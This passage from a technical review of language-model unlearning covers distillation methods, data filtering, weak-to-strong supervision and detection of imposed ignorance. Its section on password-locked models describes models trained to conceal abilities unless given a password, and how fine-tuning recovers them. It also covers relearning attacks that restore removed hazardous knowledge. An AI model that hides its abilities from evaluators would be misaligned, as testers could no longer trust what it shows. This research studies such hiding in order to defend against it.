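1. Apply ordinary unlearning to get a suppressed model with weights $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$.
2. Make a copy, shrink its weights and add random noise $N$:

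$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

3. Train the damaged copy to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs.

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights), and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.50 with a noise value of 0.30 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.30, or 0.218. Most of the change comes from shrinking the old weight, and in the experiments $\beta$ made much less difference than $\alpha$.

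In the language and arithmetic settings, training continued until the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on retained tasks or had gone through the training data once. More damage made the student more resistant but took longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of the retrained reference with 60 to 80% of the compute.

That figure counts training steps. Each distillation step also runs the teacher, which by the usual estimate adds about a third to the compute per step when the two models are the same size. Including this compute reduces the saving to between zero and a fifth, unless the developer has already stored the teacher's outputs.

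### Ability lost to the teacher and ability lost to short training

A distilled student can lose general ability in two ways, which a developer can measure separately. It inherits any loss already present in the teacher, measured by comparing the teacher with the original model, and it can lose more through incomplete distillation, measured by comparing the student with the teacher.

In the arithmetic setting, MaxEnt lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%, so the student inherited a loss of 8 points. The 95% stopping rule allowed the student's accuracy to fall about 4 points further. A student of the RMU teacher would inherit a loss of 26 points. Longer distillation can shrink the loss allowed by the stopping rule but not the inherited loss, unless a strong student surpasses its teacher, as can happen in weak-to-strong supervision.

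Zhong and colleagues saw a student inherit damage from its teacher when they tested DUET, their prompted-teacher method. They replaced the prompted teacher with a model that gradient ascent had badly damaged. When the student copied everything this teacher did, its general knowledge deteriorated substantially and it forgot poorly. When it copied the teacher only on the forget set, it forgot better but still did worse than the ordinary DUET student on every measure.

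The clearest case of loss from short training is Lee and colleagues' test on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters. After they removed knowledge measured by WMDP, a benchmark of questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, the model scored 4.88% lower on average on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects. They attribute the drop to too little distillation. Google trained Gemma-2-2B on 2 trillion tokens, and the researchers could distill on only 300 million, or 0.015% of that. In the smaller settings, repairing a model with $\alpha = 0.6$ had taken 20 to 35% of the original training data.

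Their results at different levels of damage support this explanation:

| Damage ($\alpha$, with $\beta = 0$) | MMLU accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

MMLU questions have four options, so the last model's 25% is chance level. If the teacher was equally good in each run, loss inherited from the teacher can't explain the drop from 49% to 25%. It could explain some of the drop from 55% to 49%, because 55% is the original model's score, not the teacher's.

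If the teacher were a weaker model, the student would inherit the capability gap from it, and more compute couldn't shrink that gap. A company could therefore argue that spending more on distillation would reduce the gap with UNDO, whose teacher is nearly as capable as the original model, but this argument doesn't work for a weak teacher.

### Strong models trained to answer like weaker ones

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained strong models to imitate weaker ones directly, though their purpose was to find out whether safety testers could uncover a model's hidden abilities. Their models gave strong answers when the prompt contained a password and imitated a much weaker model otherwise.

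For programming, the strong model was Deepseek-7B-Coder and the weak one was Pythia-1B, which has about a seventh as many parameters. The other tasks were competition mathematics, finding mistakes in code, and MMLU. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained the weak model to attempt each task, because otherwise it often produced nothing meaningful to imitate. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning the locked model without the password.

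On the tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer is a single letter and gives the model little to learn from. The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model, raised the locked model above Llama-7B's level, but no number of them restored the locked model's full ability.

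Rewarding correct answers also recovered the hidden ability without demonstrations, but only if the locked model sometimes answered correctly. Pythia-1B was so bad at mathematics that a model imitating it almost never produced a correct solution to reward. A very weak teacher can therefore hide an ability better than a moderately weak one, at least from an attacker who has no good examples.

In a model with both programming and mathematics locked, fine-tuning on one also restored the other, sometimes even when each had its own password. Fine-tuning on a subject that had never been locked did little to restore the locked ones.

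This could cause trouble for a developer who uses a weaker model as the target. Suppose the strong model copies the weaker one's ignorance of virology and, by accident, its poor arithmetic. The developer then trains it on a few worked sums to repair the arithmetic. If the two subjects behave as though they were locked together, this training could also restore the model's knowledge of virology. This is only a plausible extrapolation, since nobody has run this exact experiment.

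Password-locked models probably exaggerate how easily knowledge comes back. Part of their training rewards strong answers when the password is present, which preserves the ability, and ordinary unlearning includes no such training. In most of the experiments, the locking also came after the main training. In a toy task with 18-million-parameter models, models locked from the start needed two to four times more data to unlock, though still only a small amount. Lee and colleagues' later result is more convincing here because the knowledge came back quickly even though no password was involved.

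### Can removal be both cheap and robust?

Lee has since argued that the search for robust unlearning that takes little compute may be misguided. On this view, a network learns whatever structure helps it predict text, and the same structure supports many behaviours, so capabilities aren't stored separately. Removing a capability for good means rebuilding that structure, which takes more compute the more has to change. Lee thinks robust removal requires enough damage to the weights, but that such damage doesn't guarantee it.

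With UNDO, getting halfway from ordinary unlearning to the reference model's resistance took about 30% of the compute of retraining, which another researcher found underwhelming. Aiming the noise at the weights that matter most for the unwanted capability might give near-perfect resistance with 1% of the retraining compute. Lee's team agreed that this was promising and warned against treating their exact percentages as fixed.

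Another objection is that the unlearned teacher may be unnecessary. If a method such as RMU mostly makes the teacher produce noise on text that looks harmful and leaves its other outputs unchanged, the teacher acts as a classifier, and the developer could train an actual classifier to filter the data instead. The team replied that small differences in the teacher's logits on harmless text probably matter too, as in the example of the two data centres. They had not tested this, so the disagreement is still open.

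Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer the best evidence against the strong form of Lee's claim. They looked at the directions in which a model's internal activations vary while it reads forgotten text. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and ordinary unlearning mainly changes those. Relearning reverses changes along dominant directions first. In their simplified analysis, the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction $k$ after $T$ steps is about

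$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. If one direction has a hundredth of another's variance, undoing a change along it takes a hundred times as many steps. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning, therefore removes the dominant directions from the unlearning objective, so that training has to work through the minor ones.

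One experiment tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with questions about cyberattacks. After unlearning, an attacker fine-tuned the model on 80% of the forget set to see whether knowledge of the other 20% came back. With RMU, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 28.7% after unlearning, then rose to 54.6% after the attack. With the best combination of methods, it fell to 25.9% and rose only to 31.6%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 65.1% to 64.7%. All this took far less compute than retraining.

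This makes a claim of outright impossibility hard to defend, but a milder version of Lee's view could still be right. Under Xiao and colleagues' formula, a patient attacker eventually recovers the minor directions, although they argue separately that noise in the attacker's training signal would prevent reliable recovery. They also had no model retrained without the material for comparison, so it is unclear whether such a model would have returned to 31.6% or to something lower.

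### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Lee's argument for fresh weights also drew on research into subliminal learning. In the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher model with a preference for some animal generated sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to the animal and trained a student model on the rest. The student acquired the same preference, but only when it and the teacher had started from the same weights. The proposed explanation is that, when the starting weights match, training on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher. If this explanation were complete, a student with fresh weights would not acquire anything hidden in the teacher.

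Later studies disagree about how far that holds. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer between different models. After a Qwen model was trained on an OLMo teacher's numbers, it named the target animal no more often than before. For dogs, for example, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.2%. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights, and reports that the effect disappears when all the weights are trained.

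Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found the effect in full fine-tuning and between models that had little in common. They tested thousands of pairs of small models and counted how often a student favoured the target animal more than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in the animal's probability in those runs |
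|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

These counts are well above chance, so transfer does not require shared initial weights. In these Pythia models, though, sharing them makes transfer far stronger. The negative result with Qwen and OLMo is compatible with this, since an effect of a point or two that appears in a minority of runs is easy to miss.

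Copying the teacher's probabilities, which is closer to how distillation for unlearning works, produced more consistent transfer than training on text the teacher had written. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, passed its preference to every larger model in its family up to 2.8 billion parameters. But much of this transfer was fairly visible, because the teacher had been giving animal names extra probability in unrelated text, much as the earlier teacher did with "Oslo". When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the probabilities that the student copied, almost nothing passed from the 160M model to the 410M one.

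None of these experiments tested factual knowledge. A laboratory protocol consists of many specific details, unlike a simple tendency such as a fondness for bears, and a student is unlikely to reconstruct those details from faint statistical traces. For a developer who uses a weaker model, the more realistic worry is that the student will copy its unrelated preferences and habits as well as its ignorance.

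### Same-size models that never learned the topic

A few groups have built what all these methods imitate, a full-size model trained without the topic. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. For some of them, they first removed documents related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of these documents in the final stage of training.

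The filtered models did no better than chance when judging possible answers to the weapons-related questions one at a time. The researchers observed no loss on tests of unrelated ability. The models also resisted fine-tuning on up to 305 million tokens of the removed kind of text over 10,000 steps. The researchers report that earlier safeguards failed within several hundred steps.

Test scores alone can be misleading, as the comparison with Circuit Breaking shows. This method scrambles a trained model's activations on harmful text. On multiple-choice questions without an attack, the circuit-broken model appeared to know slightly less than the filtered ones. But fine-tuning it on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons quickly undid the effect. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores.

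When given a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models did well on questions they couldn't answer alone. This is a security weakness, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend further safeguards. But it is also how a capable model that had never learned the topic should behave. A weaker model might fail to understand the passage, and a strong model that copied the weaker model could learn to fail in the same way.

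In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to lack medical knowledge but retain related subjects such as biology. The largest model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on the subjects it was meant to retain. It was also ten times more resistant to fine-tuning attacks than a model trained with a leading unlearning method.

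They express the effect of filtering as a reduction in training compute, which also measures how weak a stand-in would have to be. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, had the same average loss on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. Under their recipe, in which parameters and data grow together, that unfiltered model would have roughly 20 million parameters and be far worse at everything else. The ratio grew with model size, so the larger the strong model, the weaker an ordinary model has to be to match its filtered version's ignorance.

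Filtering has to happen before training, and it depends on good labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce the dependence on labels with selective gradient masking. The method reserves one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer's feed-forward block for the unwanted topic. Text labelled as belonging to the topic updates only the reserved part. When the model trains on text labelled as safe, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Unlabelled text can update everything. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

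Mislabelled text does less harm this way, because what the model learns from it tends to end up in the reserved part even without the right label. In a test that removed Spanish from a bilingual model, the rest of the network learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from about 1 million.

The main test used several methods to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The researchers then retaught each resulting model biology until it matched one trained on unfiltered data. This took 50 steps after RMU, 325 after filtering biology articles out of the training data, and 350 after also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Selective gradient masking also took 350 steps, but it kept more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than the stricter filter. Its loss of general knowledge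 was equivalent to training with about 5% less compute, which is small compared with the capability gap of most weaker models.

The evidence comes from very small models, and the developer has to decide before training starts what might need removing. But a single run produces two models of the same size, one with the topic and one without. Shilov and colleagues suggest giving the model with the topic to trusted users, such as biosecurity researchers, and the other to everyone else. A developer who had planned ahead would have a close approximation of the retrained reference and little reason to copy a weaker model.

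## Weak-to-strong supervision: does a strong model become as limited as the one it copies?

A developer who did not plan ahead can still train a strong model on a weaker model's answers, but this only works if the strong model ends up answering like the weaker one. Research on weak-to-strong supervision has measured how closely strong models copy weak ones, although the researchers want the strong models to do better than the weak ones.

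Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI began this work in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They expected that people would one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and they studied a weak model supervising a strong one as an analogy. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers to a task and used it to label new examples. Then they fine-tuned a large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers and called its score the ceiling.

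Their main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

A student that does no better than its teacher has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0, and one that does as well as if it had trained on correct labels has a PGR of 1. In one of the paper's smaller experiments, AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, labelled photographs to train a much better vision model. The student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when the same model trained on correct labels, so its PGR was 7.6/18.3, or about 42%.

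The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, with training compute that spanned seven orders of magnitude.

| Task | What the student had to do | PGR after simple fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Judge whether an answer or statement is right | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Find the best move | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, and up to 40% or more when the gap was small |
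| Reward modelling | Predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

The student beat its teacher in almost every setting. Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language benchmarks but less in chess. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, adding a training term that rewarded confident answers, even when they contradicted the teacher, raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

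### Which mistakes the students copied

The students copied some of their teachers' errors. A student that never repeated its teacher's mistakes could agree with a teacher that is 70% accurate on at most 70% of the questions. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy. But larger students repeated fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller students, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

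Copying also increased during training. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on reward modelling often rose at first, then started to fall before the student had seen every example once. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have added about 5 percentage points to the PGR on reward modelling and about 15 on the language benchmarks, but finding the peak requires the correct answers. Burns and colleagues expect that, with unlimited data, a student simply trained on a teacher's labels would imitate the teacher perfectly and have a PGR of zero.

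How much a student copies its teacher's mistakes also depends on how predictable they are. The researchers made several sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of error. The student couldn't predict random errors, so it learned the correct pattern, but it quickly picked up errors that followed a simple rule, such as mislabelling the longest questions. In an extreme test, the researchers added the teacher's label to every question, so the student could repeat it. The average PGR fell to 0.002, compared with around 0.2 on the original tasks.

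This affects the choice of substitute target. A refusal is easy to predict and therefore easy to train into a strong model, but it is usually the wrong answer. A weaker model's mix of right and wrong answers is more realistic, though a strong model will probably take longer to learn it.

Some strong models that were fine-tuned to copy much weaker ones became worse at chess than they had been before any fine-tuning. This loss of existing ability is the side effect a developer would fear from copying a weaker model.

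Another result suggests that training on weak labels hides knowledge instead of removing it. Burns and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read correct answers from a strong model's internal activations. Its accuracy on several language benchmarks averaged 72% on the original model and 78% after the model had trained on a weak teacher's labels, even though those labels were often wrong. These benchmarks mostly test judgement and reading, so the result may not apply to a forgotten fact. But it fits the earlier finding that knowledge can survive in the weights after a model learns to answer as if it were ignorant.

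### The dilemma for counterfactual ignorance

A developer can try to remove a strong model's knowledge of a particular virus by training it to copy a weaker model that never learned about the virus. This can fail in two ways. If the strong model still does better than the weaker one on questions about the virus, it has probably kept some of the knowledge. It can also end up matching the weaker model on everything, which makes it just as bad at unrelated tasks such as arithmetic.

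Partial imitation can leave a student with too much of the skill it should forget and too little of the skills it should keep. AlexNet's student finished 7.6 points above its teacher and 10.7 points below its own ceiling. The first gap would be a problem if recognising those photographs were the skill to forget, and the second would be a problem if it were an unrelated skill.

A PGR of zero is not always the right goal on forgotten questions either. In the earlier example of four companies, the weaker model gave the true buyer 25%, the deployed model gave it 90%, and the retrained reference inferred 40% from the remaining evidence. If we use these probabilities in the PGR formula in place of accuracy, with the deployed model as the ceiling, the reference scores 0.15/0.65, or 23%. A student that scored zero would give the true buyer a lower probability than the remaining evidence supports.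 Weak-to-strong experiments don't include a model retrained without the topic, so they can't show how much of a student's lead over the weaker model comes from legitimate inference and how much comes from knowledge that should have been removed.

### Misfit: the disagreement that remains after training

Theorists have related a student's gain over its teacher to how much the two still disagree. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proved the first such result for squared error, and *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extended it to classification. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, dropped several restrictive assumptions. All three results have roughly this form:

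$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}} \le \text{Error}_{\text{teacher}} - (\text{Misfit} - \epsilon).$$

Misfit is the distance between the student's answers and the teacher's after training. The correction term $\epsilon$ is small under favourable conditions. When it is zero, the student beats its teacher by at least the misfit.

For squared error, this follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose a teacher's squared error of 5 consists of two independent parts, 4 and 1, and the student can reproduce only the second. If the student adds no errors of its own, its error is 1 and its misfit (its squared difference from the teacher) is 4. The student's error is then the teacher's error minus the misfit, 5 − 4 = 1.

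For a developer who wants the student to be ignorant, the inequality makes even a small mismatch with the teacher a concern. Suppose distillation leaves a KL divergence of 0.05 nats from the student to the teacher on forgotten questions. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, the student's loss on the correct answers is at least 0.05 nats lower than the teacher's on average, so the remaining disagreement tends to favor the correct answers. The obvious explanation is that the student is still using knowledge it was meant to lack.

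But a student could also move towards the truth by using evidence it was supposed to keep. A student that gave exactly the reference's answers about the four companies would have a misfit of 0.106 nats, and its loss on the true buyer would be 0.47 nats lower than the teacher's.

A student can also reduce its loss by being less confident than its teacher. Suppose a teacher that was never trained on someone's birthday puts 90% on one wrong date and spreads the rest evenly. A student that gives all 365 dates the same probability has a loss about 2.3 nats lower, even though it has no information about the birthday either. Xu and colleagues show that $\epsilon$ vanishes when the student matches a kind of average over the teachers that could have produced it. Averaging removes mistakes that are peculiar to one teacher, but it won't reveal a birthday that none of the teachers was trained on.

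So a lower loss is ambiguous. A better test is whether the student prefers the correct answer on facts that the retained data can't support. If it names the right birthdays for many different people, the knowledge is still in the model.

The same theory suggests that unlearning should avoid training choices that make the student's predictions more confident. Xu and colleagues find that students with more confident predictions tend to gain more over their teachers, which fits the large effect of the confidence term in the OpenAI experiments. Confidence helps in weak-to-strong supervision, but in unlearning it encourages the student to override the teacher's predictions with its existing knowledge. The same researchers also prove, in one simplified setting, that a sufficiently large student retains a positive misfit while $\epsilon$ vanishes, which guarantees that it outperforms the teacher.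 If that holds for language models, the strongest models would be the hardest to limit to a teacher's level.

### Which errors reach the student

A more recent theoretical result explains why the teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to what the student will learn. In *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), Li and Cai analyse students that learn by a linear rule, such as one that trains only a final layer on top of fixed internal features. In the simplest case, the student's error is

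$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}} = A + \text{inherited error},$$

where $A$ is the error that the student would make even with correct labels. The inherited part consists only of the teacher's errors that the student's features can express. The student filters out the rest.

In one of their examples, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending on whether it can express the teachers' largest errors. Two weaker models could therefore look equally ignorant of a topic, but the same strong model could end up more ignorant after copying one than after copying the other.

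Li and Cai also show that a developer can't always detect the difference from the models' answers alone. In two situations they construct, the teachers and students give identical answers, but the truth differs. A student that learns from the first teacher has an error 3 lower than the teacher's in one situation and 1 higher in the other. The developer needs some correct answers to tell the two situations apart. This is less of a problem in unlearning, where the developer usually has the correct answers about the forgotten topic but doesn't know what the retrained reference would say.

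The filtering result may not apply to full fine-tuning, which changes the features. A large language model can probably reproduce most of a smaller one's mistakes, and the password-locked models described earlier imitated much weaker models quite well. If large students copy few errors in practice, limited data and short training are the more likely reasons.

### What happens if training continues

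Researchers disagree about why students beat their teachers, and the explanations have different implications for a developer who keeps training until the student's outputs match the teacher's. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) groups earlier explanations into three kinds. The student may have greater capacity and better internal features. It may have stronger regularisation, a penalty that discourages it from fitting every detail of the labels. Or its training may stop before it has learned the teacher's mistakes.

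*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows how stopping training early can keep a student more accurate than its teacher. In the paper's setup, each input has easy patterns, hard patterns or both. The teacher can use only easy patterns, so it guesses at random when an input has only hard ones. The student learns the hard patterns from inputs that contain both kinds, which the teacher mostly labels correctly. With plenty of data, the student can reach almost zero error while its answers still differ from some of the teacher's labels. When training continued until the student fitted every label, its error returned to about the teacher's level.

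The student in this example started with no hidden knowledge and worked out the hard patterns from the inputs and the teacher's correct labels. This is another reason not to assume that every gain over an ignorant teacher comes from the forget set.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) also finds that the stopping time matters. It studies simple two-layer networks, where wider networks are stronger. In the best case, the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error tenfold reduces the student's a hundredfold. At other stopping times, the gain is smaller or disappears.

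Zeinalpour and Najafi show that none of these three advantages is necessary. In their first setting, the teacher and student are identical linear models, and the student trains to full convergence without any penalty. The student can still outperform the teacher if the number of teacher-labelled examples is in a middle range, where it has enough information to learn the main pattern but not enough to copy the teacher exactly. With fewer examples it learns too little, and with more it reproduces the teacher's noise. Zeinalpour and Najafi call the limiting resource an active bottleneck. When the student is wider than the teacher, the bottleneck can be either the number of examples or the student's width.

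These explanations lead to different expectations about the student's advantage:

| Proposed cause | More passes over the same examples | More examples labelled by the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The student can't express the teacher's errors | Advantage remains | Advantage remains |
| Regularisation | Remains while the penalty applies | Depends on the strength of the penalty |
| Early stopping | Shrinks and may vanish | Shrinks if they add training steps |
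| Bottleneck in the number of examples | Remains | Eventually vanishes |
| Bottleneck in the student's width | Remains | Remains |

Evidence from language models favours the explanations in which a student's advantage over its teacher is temporary. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters only on their teachers' output distributions, which is close to what a developer would do when copying a weaker model. Some students larger than their teachers outperformed them, but only when distillation data was limited. With enough tokens, these students' loss on real text rose again until it matched their teachers'.

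These students started from random weights, so they had no earlier knowledge to suppress. But in the English and Korean experiment described earlier, a model that knew Korean learned to match almost exactly the outputs of one that didn't. A strong model therefore seems likely to become as limited as its teacher, at least in its answers, if it trains long enough on enough of the teacher's outputs.

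A forget set of only a few hundred questions may not provide enough examples. In that case, repeating the same questions won't close the gap on new ones. The developer would need many different questions about the topic, which is feasible because the weaker model can answer as many as the developer can write.

### Raising ability and lowering it

Weak-to-strong studies usually train a model on labels or worked reasoning to raise its ability, whereas unlearning with a weaker model uses whole output distributions to lower it. The labels in the OpenAI language experiments included the teacher's probabilities for only two options, and each label in the chess experiments was a single move. A full distribution over possible next tokens contains much more detail about the teacher, so a student should be able to copy the teacher more closely.

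A typical weak supervisor is right more often than chance, so its labels can steer a strong student towards answering correctly in general. But a weaker model that knows nothing about someone's birthday gives answers unrelated to the truth. Training on those answers wouldn't encourage the student to recall the right date, so the leakage seen in weak-to-strong experiments may be much smaller for arbitrary facts.

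This leak could be serious for topics that a weaker model partly understands. Suppose the teacher answers 70% of virology questions correctly by applying general biology. The simplest pattern in its answers may be that they are correct. A strong student that learns to answer correctly could then get some of the other 30% right, using knowledge it was meant to lose. If so, a weaker target would leak most on the connected subjects where its answers also differ most from the retrained reference's. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

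### Transferring a difference instead of a whole model

*Allspark* (2026) notes that recent weak-to-strong methods often transfer the change that training made to a weak model instead of the weak model's whole behaviour. The most relevant example is *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token, so training covers the situations that the student's own answers lead to.

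Their student was Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model. The teacher was a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family after extra training on mathematics. For the alternative method, they subtracted the teacher's logits before this extra training from its logits after it, multiplied the difference by a strength $\alpha$, and added the result to the student's original logits. This is the correction from the theory section with its sign reversed, because the aim here is to add an ability. They then trained the student on the combined target, so the small models were not needed after training.

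| Model | Competition mathematics | GPQA-Diamond (science) | IFBench (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B student before training | 17.0 | 38.9 | 26.3 |
| 4B expert teacher | 48.8 | 51.8 | 26.0 |
| Student after copying the teacher directly | 46.5 | 54.4 | 25.9 |
| Student after the logit-difference method | 51.8 | 56.5 | 27.0 |

The teacher was smaller than the student but far better at mathematics, so it was "weak" only in size. Direct copying raised the student's score to 2.3 points below the teacher's. Yu and colleagues point out that perfect copying would only reproduce the teacher, so more training of that kind should not make the student better than the teacher. The logit-difference method did make the student better than its teacher, because the target also included the larger model's own ability.

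Another experiment used a pair of models that were both worse at mathematics than the student. The pair were ordinary 4B and 0.6B models, which scored 14.9 and 1.7. Adding the difference between their logits to the student's logits raised the student's score from 17.0 to 23.0. Plain copying of either model would have aimed at a lower score than the student already had. This is good evidence that the difference between two weak models can carry useful information that neither model's own answers would provide.

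For unlearning, the equivalent would be to train the strong model on its own logits minus the forget set's effect on a pair of small models. The results make that more plausible, but the 8B student was only twice the size of the larger helper and came from the same family. The researchers could also tune $\alpha$ against test scores, and performance on most benchmarks fell when $\alpha$ was too high. As with the earlier corrections, a developer who wants counterfactual ignorance has no such scores to tune against.

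### Whether a restricted target stays restricted

The dilemma looks easier to avoid if the strong model copies the weaker one only on questions about the material to be forgotten, and copies its own original answers on all other questions. The earlier experiment with couch photographs supports this approach, because the student kept most of its general accuracy even though its teacher for the deleted images was very weak.

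Even with this restriction, the student has to train long enough to stop outperforming its teacher on forgotten questions. As its performance on those questions approaches the teacher's, it also loses more of the inferences that the retrained reference would have made.

Training on one subject also affects others. In the table above, the student trained only on mathematics, but copying the teacher directly raised its science score by 15.5 points, to above the teacher's own. Its score for following instructions fell by 0.4 points, to just below the teacher's. Yu and colleagues consider this drop consistent with the student absorbing the small model's limitations. That could be right, but the drop is small enough to be chance, and the teacher was only 0.3 points worse than the student before training. A teacher much worse than the student at something unrelated to mathematics would make the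 test more informative.

*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that such effects spread further when the teacher and student share an origin. With a same-origin teacher, students trained only on short mathematics problems in English also came close to the teacher's level on Chinese problems and on problems requiring longer reasoning. A teacher of a different origin produced smaller gains, even when it was better at the task.

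If ignorance spreads in the same way, an older checkpoint of the strong model would be a better teacher for a topic that people can ask about in many languages. A small model from another developer might make the strong model ignorant in English but leave it knowledgeable in Chinese. But the same spread could also give the strong model the older checkpoint's other weaknesses in subjects close to the forgotten topic. Both are guesses based on experiments that raised ability rather than lowered it.

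There is some direct evidence that narrow training can make a model worse at related tasks. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models only on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models got better at easy and moderately difficult puzzles but worse at the hardest ones. No weak teacher was involved, so the choice of puzzles alone was enough to cause the loss.

Training on real text alongside a weaker model's predictions can protect the abilities a developer wants to keep. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student from scratch with each of 24 teachers, while also training it on the actual next word in each text. One teacher had 0.7 billion parameters and had seen 30 billion tokens, compared with the student's 50 billion. With a weight of 0.2 on this teacher's predictions, the student's average benchmark accuracy was 1.3% higher than without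 a teacher, but it became slightly worse at predicting text like its training data. The two weakest teachers lowered every average. Training on a teacher's predictions alone was generally worse than training on both.

This supports training the student on real text for retained subjects, where it should be free to outperform a weak teacher. On forgotten subjects, real text would defeat the purpose because it contains the knowledge that the developer wants to remove. The two kinds of training therefore have to apply to different questions, but some questions involve both forgotten knowledge and retained skills, like the earlier one about a forgotten company's growth rate. Sorting questions can't separate the teacher's ignorance of the company, which the student should copy, from its weak arithmetic, which the student shouldn't copy, although a logit difference might.

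## Detection studies: can an outsider tell that ignorance was imposed?

A developer might release a strong model that answers questions about a virus as a weaker model would, with its arithmetic intact. An outsider may still be able to tell that the developer imposed this ignorance. The outsider could be a regulator checking that a company really removed the knowledge, or an attacker deciding which models are worth trying to retrain.

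An outsider may want to know whether the developer altered the model, what they removed, and which model supplied the new answers. These questions are easier to answer with more access to the model. A chatbot's users see only text, though some services also give token probabilities. Anyone who downloads the weights can read the internal activations, and may have kept a copy of the model from before the change.

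Most detection studies test whether an altered model differs from the original. But a reference model retrained without the knowledge would also differ from the original, so this difference alone doesn't show that the ignorance was imposed. A developer who wants counterfactual ignorance needs the altered model to be hard to tell from the reference, and few studies check this.

### Whether the developer altered the model

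In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell four open models from copies that had been trained to unlearn the weapons-related material in WMDP. For the unlearning, they used either RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on that material, or negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains the model to move away from its original answers. Each classifier was a small network that took as input either the text of an answer or the activations from which the model computes its logits.

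The table gives the classifier's accuracy for RMU when it saw only text. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Questions on the forgotten topic | General exam questions (MMLU) | Ordinary chat (UltraChat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6% | 53.7% | 50.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1% | 76.9% | 65.1% |
| Yi-34B | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% |

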